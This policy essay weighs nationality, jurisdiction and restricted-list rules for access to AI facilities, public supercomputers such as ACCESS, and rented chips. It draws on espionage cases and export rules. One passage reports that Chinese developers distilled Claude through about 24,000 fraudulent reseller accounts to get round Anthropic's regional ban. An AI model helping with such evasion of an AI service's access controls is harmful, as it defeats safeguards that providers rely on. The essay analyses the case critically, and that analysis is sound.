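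*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021) draws on a database of the programme's cases built by reporters for MIT Technology Review. It found that nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many of the later cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The legal scholar Rowe examined the prosecutions of university professors and found that none was charged with economic espionage, although officials had labelled them spies. An operator who counted every defendant in the programme as a hostile user would overestimate the danger from Chinese researchers. Andrew Kim, a legal scholar who studied the sentences, told MIT Technology Review that the size of the racial disparities raised concerns about unequal punishment.

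One bias may work in the other direction. Nowrasteh thinks many of China's helpers are scientists and engineers who get caught because they are amateurs at spying. Trained agents probably get caught less often. H is higher than the data suggest if most of the trained agents are Chinese citizens, and lower if China prefers to use Americans for its most delicate work.

H could therefore plausibly be between 30 and 70 percent. At the example facility, assuming half of blocked attempts go ahead by another route, the rule would then prevent between 6 and 14 percent of expected loss. H would have to reach 80 percent for the rule to prevent as much expected loss as monitoring. The substitution rate matters more than H, because it could plausibly be close to zero in some settings and close to 100 percent in others.

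### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding is the clearest example of a thief whom a nationality rule would have stopped. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had authorised access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, according to the indictment, he began uploading hundreds of files to a personal account in 2022. Within weeks, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He also founded his own company in China, and he did not tell Google about either company.

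In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of those counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that no evidence at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from the Chinese government.

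The judge let the theft convictions stand (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Ding was greedy, and there is no sign that anyone coerced him. An employer could look for secret jobs and uploads like his in staff of any nationality. But Google had safeguards, and he still took thousands of pages. Even a rich company may struggle to stop 40 percent of misuse through monitoring.

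In the second case, OpenAI staff found a recording device on September 30, 2026, behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and an engineer at OpenAI, with intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

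A prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. The week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence of espionage, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors also say he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government, while his lawyer denies any special or covert ties, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). By early December the government was asking to return him to custody, citing his Saudi connections, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported. His trial is due to start in January 2027.

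Whatever the verdict, the case shows how easily a nationality rule can miss someone, because it depends on guessing correctly which countries' citizens will steal. Alfozan holds a green card, so US export law does not treat him as a foreign person. A facility that admitted only US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees would have let him in, as would one that barred only citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November 6, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A ban on Saudi citizens would have excluded him, but before October 2026 few people would have proposed one for an AI company.

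He allegedly used a microphone in a room where he had no permission to attend meetings, and logs of his computer activity would not have revealed it. OpenAI's staff found the device about two days after it was installed, and security cameras had filmed him near the room. For this kind of theft, searching rooms and controlling who can enter them are more useful than monitoring accounts.

### How blocked attempts find another route

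Nowrasteh expects that if the United States banned Chinese immigration and travel, China would recruit more Americans and people from third countries, and hack more from home. He had no data on how much of the lost spying this would replace. But 38 percent of the people identified as spying for China were born outside China, so it already has experience recruiting such people. In 2006 China set up Project 111 to attract 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a paper from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Most scientists who accept such offers aren't spies, but the programme gives China contact with many people whom a nationality rule would allow in.

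Saudi Arabia seems to have used both a Saudi citizen and an American as insiders at Twitter. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee and American citizen, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. Prosecutors accused his colleague Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, of similar work, but he had left the country, according to The Straits Times. A rule against Saudi citizens would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo.

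North Korea is a harder test, because its citizens cannot lawfully get jobs at American companies. Its government has nevertheless placed many of them in remote technical jobs under false identities. In June 2025 the Justice Department described one scheme that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Accomplices in the United States received the companies' laptops and kept them switched on at home, so that workers overseas could operate them and appear to be in America. Someone abroad used the scheme to reach export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

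Those employers did check citizenship documents, and the documents belonged to real Americans. The same trick could work on a shared facility that admits users after an emailed passport scan and a video call. It would be much harder to use on a facility that meets each user in person, or that relies on a university department where colleagues have known the applicant for years.

The copying of American AI models shows substitution on a far larger scale. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic already refused to serve China and Chinese-owned companies, but in February 2026 it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had put more than 16 million exchanges through Claude, using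 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Commercial resellers supplied the access, replacing accounts as Anthropic closed them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

Anthropic's restrictions are jurisdiction rules, but a nationality rule would probably have been no more effective against fake accounts. The episode is good evidence that a determined company can get around a ban from a public service. It doesn't give a value for S, because nobody knows how much copying the ban deterred or how much more the companies paid to go through resellers. It is also a poor guide to a facility with 5,000 known users, where 20,000 new accounts would be hard to overlook. An adversary that wants computing time may not need the facility if it can rent chips through a third country, as US officials have suspected Chinese companies of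 doing through Megaspeed in Singapore.

S therefore depends mostly on what the adversary wants and how the facility checks identity. The next table applies the formula to three settings. The figures are invented, and H is 60 percent throughout.

| Setting | A | S | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot; customers sign up online | 90% | 95% | 2.7% |
| Shared supercomputer; remote users, documents checked once | 40% | 50% | 12% |
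| Locked room for testing unreleased models; identity checked in person | 95% | 20% | 45.6% |

A nationality rule adds the most security in the locked room, because an excluded spy has few other ways to see the same answers. But a locked room also has few users, so an operator can investigate each of them properly. That makes it the easiest place to replace the rule with graded vetting, in which checks get stricter as access gets deeper.

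### The case for a nationality rule

Supporters of nationality rules argue that a state can force an honest person to act against a facility after she has passed every check. Interviews and references show only what she was like when she applied, and monitoring can detect only what she does later. Citizenship is one of the few warning signs available before any threat is made against her.

There is little evidence on how often China threatens its own citizens abroad. A Defense Department study of Americans who spied on their own country, described by the Federation of American Scientists, found that foreign coercion had become less important and divided loyalties more important. About two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered. They were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens, but 65 percent were born in America. The study covered only Americans, so it can't show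 how common such threats are among Chinese citizens. It does show that a state can find willing helpers without threatening anyone, including many whom a nationality rule would admit.

A nationality rule is also easy to apply. An operator can check 5,000 passports in a few weeks, and the rule takes effect at once. Useful monitoring takes software, skilled reviewers and some idea of what theft looks like. It works worst against a tester who reads a dangerous answer and memorises it, because her logs will look like any other tester's. If monitoring stops only 20 percent of misuse, it prevents 8 percent of expected loss. The nationality rule then prevents more, unless over two thirds of blocked attempts are made by another route instead. This is a strong argument for a nationality rule at a small facility with no security staff.

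The last argument is that most theft goes undetected. In January 2022, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology and was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Nowrasteh found only 15 China-born spies identified in 2019, eight who had spied on the government and seven who had stolen trade secrets. Much of the gap has other explanations, since the FBI's total includes hacking from abroad and an investigation may find nothing, but some of it is probably successful spying.

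Some claims go well beyond the evidence. A whistleblower has suggested, without offering proof, that Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*.

Undetected theft increases the expected loss, but it doesn't by itself change the percentage that the rule prevents. That percentage rises only if undetected thieves are more likely than known ones to hold the excluded citizenships. The larger loss can still change whether the rule is worth its cost. Suppose each of the 247 harmless users does research at the facility worth $100,000 a year. Excluding them then costs $24.7 million a year. If the rule prevents 12 percent of the expected loss, it pays for itself once that loss exceeds about $206 million a year. If the operator already monitors everyone, the rule adds only 2.4 to 7.2 percentage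 points, and the break-even loss is between about $340 million and $1 billion a year.

An allocation of university computing time is worth much less than that. The weights of a leading unreleased model could be worth far more, but few of the 247 would have access to them. The break-even figure is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting a few accounts than for excluding everyone with a certain passport.

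### What JASON found

The National Science Foundation asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, whether foreign influence threatened the research it funded. JASON's report, *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), accepted that there was a real problem, because some researchers had hidden their commitments to foreign institutions and some collaborations had been one-sided. It criticised the conduct of the Chinese government and its institutions in particular. But it found that the scale and scope of the problem remained poorly defined, and that universities and government agencies did not share an understanding of the risks or of the harm restrictions might do.

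JASON recommended that everyone disclose outside commitments and conflicts of interest, rather than that researchers be sorted by nationality. It wanted universities and the foundation to treat a failure to disclose as a presumptive violation of research integrity. Ding's undisclosed jobs in China are the kind of commitment such a rule covers, although he worked for a company and lied to it. JASON also supported a 1985 presidential directive that leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and has the government classify whatever it needs to keep secret. It emphasised how much scientists born abroad have contributed to American science and national security.

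These findings are strong evidence against a nationality rule for most users of a shared supercomputer. These users run their own code and intend to publish the results, and a spy gains little by stealing results that will soon be public. The findings are much weaker evidence about unreleased models and their weights, which developers do not intend to publish and JASON did not study. Either side could also use JASON's remark about scale. If nobody had measured the problem, nobody could show that it was small, and a government that wanted to restrict access could reasonably argue that it should not wait for a theft to find out. The foundation's grantees could reply that the same government held the case files and had published very little from them.

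## Setting the rules for publicly funded supercomputers

The US government first tried to keep foreign scientists off university supercomputers in 1985. That March the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $200 million for national supercomputer centres at four universities, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. Its contract for the Princeton centre required the universities there to turn away citizens of the Soviet bloc, China and other countries under high-technology export controls, although nobody was to do classified work on the machines.

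According to *Curb on Campus Computers*, a 1985 press report, officials feared that Soviet scholars would use the supercomputers to solve problems in aerodynamics, nuclear weapons and code-breaking, rather than copy the hardware. They wanted to protect computing time, which was then unusually valuable to an adversary. Experts generally agreed that the Soviet Union had no supercomputers, so a Soviet physicist turned away from Princeton had few other places to go. China now has its own supercomputers and its companies can rent chips abroad, so a Chinese researcher turned away today is probably much more likely to find computing time elsewhere.

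The universities objected, partly because they didn't want their staff to police foreign colleagues. Physics Today reported that NSF dropped the requirement for Illinois and Cornell after an exchange of letters and visits. But NSF's general counsel said the agency would have to enforce any national policy the President signed. A university that disliked such a policy could change its own rules, leave the programme or pay for its own supercomputer.

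Several agencies were already working on a national policy. An interagency memo that the CIA later released lists three options for nationals of the countries targeted by COCOM, the Western allies' export control group. The government could refuse them access, starting with their visas; refuse them access with some exceptions; or let them use the machines indirectly while each machine's managers monitored the work.

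The countries covered by the proposal changed as it developed. The Princeton contract covered China, but the policy under discussion in November covered the Soviet bloc, North Korea and Vietnam, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. The American Physical Society's council accepted that the government could classify information, but said barring certain foreigners from unclassified machines would harm research and eventually threaten America's technological lead. By February 1986 the government had apparently won, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another*, which called the limits unnecessary and ineffective.

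In September 1985, in the middle of this dispute, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the directive on open research that JASON later endorsed. The White House's *NSDD-189* (1985) cites a 1982 study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, which found that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. The directive relies on classification to protect secrets and rules out restrictions on how researchers conduct or report unclassified federally funded work, except where a statute provides for them.

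The same administration could support both policies because NSDD-189 is mainly about what scientists learn and publish, while the supercomputer limits were about who could run a program. A university can't use the directive to show that a foreign scientist is entitled to an account. It has a better argument when a rule removes someone from an open research project, because that restricts how the team conducts its work.

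### How ACCESS admitted people abroad

ACCESS, the current national programme, has a five-year, $52 million NSF award but owns no supercomputers. It handles the applications and accounts for machines run by universities and other centres. A researcher at a US institution applies to lead a project and receives credits, which she exchanges for time on a particular machine if its operator agrees. She can add collaborators, including those abroad, once they register with ACCESS. ACCESS's allocation policies require her to have a substantive role in the project, so she can't act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. Applicants must also be prepared to publish their work.

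ACCESS had a jurisdiction rule for project leaders and a much looser rule for everyone else. It tightened its requirements on September 24, 2025. Project leaders needed a US affiliation, and every user needed an institutional email address matching their listed institution, according to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025). Gmail and Yahoo addresses no longer qualified. Existing projects could continue, but ACCESS would not process extensions or other new requests for people who did not meet the requirements.

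Six days later NSF ordered the operators of supercomputers it had funded to keep out anyone associated with organisations on four lists. ACCESS already displayed a restriction on state sponsors of terrorism, which made ACCESS (2025) a programme with five exclusion lists:

- state sponsors of terrorism
- the Entity List
- companies in which a 2021 executive order bars Americans from investing, because of links to China's military or surveillance industries
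- companies that the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies
- foreign institutions that the Pentagon has linked to improper technology transfer or recruitment of researchers

ACCESS had by then removed eight users because of ties to institutions on the Entity List, according to its council minutes for September 30, 2025. People with ties to listed institutions had therefore been given accounts, and a simple check of affiliations could find some of them.

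The first entry on the list of exclusions is badly drafted. The other four lists name organisations or people, but a state sponsor of terrorism is a country. It is unclear whether an Iranian doctoral student in Ohio is "associated" with Iran because of her passport, or only if she works for an Iranian institution. Some readers could therefore interpret a rule based on lists as a restriction on nationality.

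ACCESS also gave different answers about whether collaborators abroad could use its machines. The full policy still allowed them to in May 2026, unless they were on an exclusion list. But according to a summary on ACCESS's *Announcements* page, all users needed a US affiliation, and the council minutes for January 20, 2026 record that people who were only at a foreign institution could not use the machines. According to the minutes for March 24, 2026, a council member asked whether a project leader could add people from anywhere fairly easily, and a colleague on the allocations team said yes, as long as those people registered first.

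### What the login menu could show

On January 15, 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged NSF to revoke all Chinese entities' access to ACCESS. In his letter, the Select Committee on China (2026) stated that Chinese institutions, including some on US restricted lists, had obtained approved access and login credentials. The committee named the military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. An ACCESS machine at Texas A&M University has Nvidia H100 chips, which need a licence for export to China. Moolenaar feared that Chinese institutions could train models on such chips remotely without importing them.

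The evidence for these accounts was a menu on the ACCESS login page. CILogon, the service that runs the page, lets people sign in to research websites with their university username and password. The menu lists institutions whose login systems CILogon can recognise. Many are listed through eduGAIN, which connects national networks of university login systems so that a website in one country can accept a login from another. A university can therefore appear in the menu because it joined its national network, even if nobody there has heard of ACCESS.

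ACCESS's council minutes for March 17, 2026 support this reading. They report that some small American colleges can't offer their staff an institutional login because they don't take part in Internet2, the network organisation that runs the American login federation. People at an institution missing from the menu register with an ACCESS password instead, so the menu doesn't show which institutions have users.

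Before someone who has signed in can run a job, he must register, a US project leader must add him to a project with time on a machine, and the machine's operator must give him an account. The menu shows only that people at a listed university could attempt the first of these steps with their usual password.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* reports that its journalist searched the same menu for "China" and saw dozens of academic institutions. FDD's *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter limits, treats this as verification of the committee's findings, but repeating the search confirms only what the menu contained. The brief acknowledges that the extent of Chinese universities' access remained unclear,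 but it also suggests that the United States may have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research, a claim that neither the menu nor the news report supports.

Moolenaar's concern was still reasonable. Until the autumn of 2025, ACCESS had not screened users against most of the lists, its leaders knew that many profiles were incomplete, and eight users were in fact removed. Removing military universities from the menu would also have taken little effort, but it would have done little for security. Someone whose university was no longer listed could register with an ACCESS password instead, and only a check of affiliations would stop them.

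The committee asked for the right records: a list of Chinese entities with credentials, the projects and machines each had used, and any case in which a Chinese user had received time while an American was waiting. The deadline was February 6. Neither the committee's later statements nor the programme's minutes report the answers, the number of accounts held at Chinese institutions, the hours those accounts used or any resulting harm.

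The value of the computing used would depend heavily on the hours. Eight people who registered but never ran a job would have used none. If each had used 100 GPUs for a year, the total would be about $37 million at the price SpaceX first charged Anthropic.

### What NSF required next

NSF sent ACCESS a list of demands on February 19 and allowed two weeks for a plan. As the council minutes for February 24, 2026 set out, the new process had to work as follows:

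1. A project leader declares whether the project will have international users.
2. She gives each one's name and affiliation, explains why the project needs them, and attests that they are eligible.
3. ACCESS verifies this before it approves the project.
4. She recertifies them every year, and ACCESS sends NSF a list of international users every six months.

ACCESS and the operators also had to agree on what counted as an active account and make their records match. NSF later asked for affiliations down to the department or other sub-unit, which is sensible because a restricted list can include one laboratory inside a larger institution.

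The staff who had to check names against lists expected errors, such as confusing the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, with the Beijing Institute of Fashion Technology. One council member suggested that NSF certify a list of allowed institutions so that every operator would work from the same names.

The council approved a plan on March 3, on condition that ACCESS also start removing users with personal email addresses. The minutes of that meeting list more than 700 international users whose accounts ACCESS could disable immediately, and about 1,300 people with Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses who had run jobs in the past year. The two groups may overlap. According to the minutes, the restrictions had previously concerned only certain countries but now covered all international users. A Canadian astronomer, for example, therefore faced checks that the original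 concern about China would not have required.

ACCESS leaders knew of several ways around the plan. A university that operates a machine can add a user without telling ACCESS, which can object but can't prevent it. Some people at foreign institutions keep a University of Illinois email address for years after a visit, so a check of email domains treats them as American. Others qualify while at a US university and then move abroad. Operators also give out some machine time themselves, and the people who receive it are checked only once, not twice like ACCESS users. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had begun a nightly audit that compares its accounts with those of ACCESS, which should catch some of these people.

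Science gateways are a larger gap. A gateway is a website that runs jobs on a supercomputer for its visitors through one shared account, so the operator may not know who they are. The council left gateways out of the new plan for now because their visitors never log in to the machine. This protects the machine's security, but visitors can still get computing time without logging in. The exception is harmless if the gateway offers only a few fixed programs, such as a tool for predicting protein shapes, but much riskier if visitors can upload their own code. One of the programme's cybersecurity staff warned that gateways unable to identify their users might have to close or make every visitor register for an ACCESS account, which would defeat much of their purpose.

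In May Moolenaar declared the reforms a success. NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and immediately terminated their accounts, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). Project leaders now had to certify that collaborators had no ties to restricted entities, and NSF would review international users every six months. The statement doesn't include the number of ineligible users or the reasons they were ineligible. They may have included people who worked for Chinese military universities as well as Americans with Gmail addresses, since the policy made both ineligible.

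NSF went much further on July 8, announcing that its money could no longer support research in collaboration with organisations on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. During an NSF award, its senior researchers may not hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research support from one. NSF planned to apply the policy from October 1, 2026, and told ACCESS that the programme would be affected. According to the council minutes for July 21, 2026, ACCESS's leaders thought the policy mostly defined more clearly what they were already doing, and they aimed to launch their new process for international users by the end of that month.

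The lists come from different laws and serve different purposes, according to the University of California, San Francisco. Together they cover so many organisations that the policy would ban collaboration with nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a *Science* report reposted by the DC Sociological Society. A list rule is meant to spare people whose institutions have done nothing wrong, but a long enough list has almost the same effect as a jurisdiction rule. *Science* also reported that NSF was abandoning its attempt to weigh the risks of each collaboration against the benefits. JASON had given NSF very different advice in 2019, recommending disclosure.

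In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the policy as common sense, argued that most universities had failed to adopt such a standard voluntarily despite years of warnings, and asked Congress to make it law. A list is practical because a university can look up a name on it, whereas judging a collaboration's risk takes expertise that a small college may not have. But the scope of "research in collaboration with" a listed organisation was still undefined in the summer, according to Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*. Universities that wrongly certify compliance may be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain government money. A cautious university lawyer would probably advise researchers to avoid all Chinese institutions, even unlisted ones.

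### How other public facilities draw the line

Congress has considered a bill to make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. The version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would admit researchers, educators and students based in the United States at qualifying American organisations. It has no citizenship test for users, but the staff who run the resource, who have the deepest access, would have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

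Another clause in the bill could exclude far more people than its drafters probably intended. A qualifying organisation "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. New York University has a campus in Shanghai, so the clause, read literally, would bar all of its researchers in New York, even though they could use the resource if they moved to a university with no campus in China. Drafters could exclude only the Shanghai campus by applying the test to each user's place of work.

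US national laboratories use citizenship to decide who can use their supercomputers, but they don't always exclude Chinese citizens. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, an Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, generally allows foreign nationals to use the lab's supercomputers from inside or outside the United States. It bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and anyone located in those countries or in Crimea. China and Russia are not on the list, so the rule follows US sanctions more closely than the risk of technology theft.

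The nuclear weapons laboratories are stricter. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. This limit on physical entry is much easier to justify for visitors, who could see equipment and overhear conversations, than it would be for remote users of an open research machine.

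Eligibility for EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, depends on where users live or where their organisations are based. Its founding regulation opens the EU's share of computing time to users in member states and in countries associated with certain EU research and digital programmes.

Under rules approved in May 2026, Sweden's national academic supercomputing service, NAISS, allows access only while the user is in the EU or in certain other countries, such as Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (NAISS, 2026). Users must also have no ties to organisations under sanctions or export restrictions, and must not hide their location with a virtual private network. NAISS can screen users and suspend them without notice. The rules exist partly because NAISS's contracts with hardware and software suppliers oblige it to follow US export restrictions.

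A Chinese citizen working in Uppsala can therefore use the Swedish machines if she has no restricted ties, but her Swedish supervisor cannot use them while he is at a conference in Brazil. The rule makes more sense as a way to comply with export law than as a way to keep out spies, because sending technical data to Brazil can be an export regardless of who receives it.

| Facility | Who may use it | People abroad | Citizenship and listed ties |
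|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Leaders at US institutions, and collaborators they add | Allowed in the written policy, after checks | Five exclusion lists; no explicit citizenship test |
| NAIRR pilot | Researchers in the US at US institutions | Can't apply | No general citizenship test; individual machines may add conditions |
| NAIRR bill | Mainly people in the US at qualifying US organisations | Mostly excluded | No citizenship test for users; their organisation may not operate in a country of concern |
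| NLR | People doing work that the laboratory or its department has authorised | Generally allowed | Bars citizens of five countries and people under US sanctions |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories (entry to the site) | Authorised visitors and staff | Does not apply | Bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without a waiver |
| EuroHPC (the EU's share) | Users living or based in the EU or an associated country | Only from associated countries | No general citizenship test |
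| NAISS | Members of approved projects | Only while in an approved country | Bars sanctioned people and restricted ties; no citizenship test |

Most of these facilities admit a Chinese doctoral student at a local university and exclude a researcher at a Chinese military institute. They differ much more over scientists in friendly countries and over Iranians. An Iranian doctoral student would be barred at NLR wherever she studied, could use NAISS from Stockholm if she had no sanctioned ties, and would have to ask ACCESS how it defines "associated" to find out whether she was eligible.

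### Records that would show whether a rule worked

A count of closed accounts is almost useless by itself for judging an eligibility rule. Suppose an operator closes 1,000 accounts under rules like those of ACCESS. 940 of the owners replace a Gmail address with a university one and return, 50 never reply, and 10 turn out to work for listed institutions. The operator could truthfully announce that it had terminated 1,000 ineligible accounts, but only 10 of them were relevant to the rule's purpose. If 7 of those 10 had never run a job, the rule stopped 3 people who were using the machines.

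To find this out, an operator would need to keep five kinds of record, starting before the rule takes effect:

- **Closures:** the reason for each one, the user's institution, the list it appeared on, and whether the user later proved the match wrong.
- **Use:** the hours each account consumed, on which chips, and how much data it moved. For gateways, this means knowing which visitor submitted each job.
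- **Content:** a review by specialists of what the removed users ran, with a sample of other users for comparison.
- **Returns:** whether a refused person, or the same work, came back through another institution, project or gateway.
- **Costs:** staff time, delays to approved projects, and the research that stopped.

The lists that ACCESS must send to NSF every six months cover part of the first item. NSF can use the names and affiliations to check whether international users still meet the rules, but not to see what anyone did with the machines. The lists also leave out Americans who have undisclosed jobs at listed institutions.

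Records of returns only partly help to estimate the substitution rate, because an operator can see when a refused applicant tries again through its own gateway but not when one rents chips in Singapore. To get a better estimate, a government would have to combine records from several centres and commercial providers.

Operators can judge the rule from old job logs, if they have kept them. For example, they could check whether any of the eight users whom ACCESS removed in September 2025 had ever run a program on an H100. Waiting to see whether anything bad happens would take much longer. Even with no rule, a facility that expects one serious misuse every ten years has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and about a 37 percent chance of getting through a decade.

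## Limiting rented computing power by the customer's home country

A Chinese AI developer that cannot get time on an American public supercomputer can rent similar chips from a commercial data centre. Until November 2026 it could usually do so openly. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its export controls covered only goods, software and technical information, and someone who rents computing power receives none of these. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

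Chinese companies made heavy use of the gap. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where they planned to train a model and take it home. Tencent arranged to rent far more computing power, with access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider under contracts worth $1.2 billion, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

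The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that overseas rentals would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of that year and 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. These figures are rough because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out, cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and may not tell the US government either.

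### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting without blocking any rentals. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian company that bought American chips and rented them out itself.

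The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It limited chip exports to most countries and restricted rentals indirectly. The rule put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, rather than on the use of the chips, and presumed that some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an illegal export of such weights, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule imposed worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products, whatever their use (SIA (2025)). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

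Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat some remote use of controlled technology as an export. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS then issued a rule without the new law, and it is unclear whether the agency has authority for the whole rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

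### Who counts as a restricted customer

BIS announced the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, until January 19, 2027. Suppliers of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides restricted companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

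A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is a jurisdiction rule, so it covers a British engineer at the London subsidiary of a Chinese company but not a Chinese engineer at a British company. Lebanon and Cambodia are also on the embargo list, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule therefore treats a Lebanese software company like a Chinese one, although the main concern is China.

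Companies controlled by an individual are harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese citizen living in Beijing owns a start-up in Singapore. Because the start-up has no parent company and is headquartered in Singapore, it seems to fall outside the licensing test. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group as including businesses that people in China own or control. In the final version, BIS should make clear whether the rule covers such companies, because otherwise a founder could avoid it by holding the shares personally.

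The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean contractor rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre has to count those chips too. The same applies if the contractor supplies models to the Chinese company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A broad reading could include a French developer that sells an ordinary chatbot service to a Chinese carmaker.

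The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent from a data centre in Texas. American cloud companies are unlikely to take the risk, according to analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent elsewhere anyway, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

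### What 12 million in total processing performance means

The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × R × L

R is the greatest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula multiplies R by 2 to count both steps. L is the length in bits of the numbers involved. Including L stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

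Nvidia's H100 does about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can provide at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence. Figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) show that each newer chip uses much more of the allowance.

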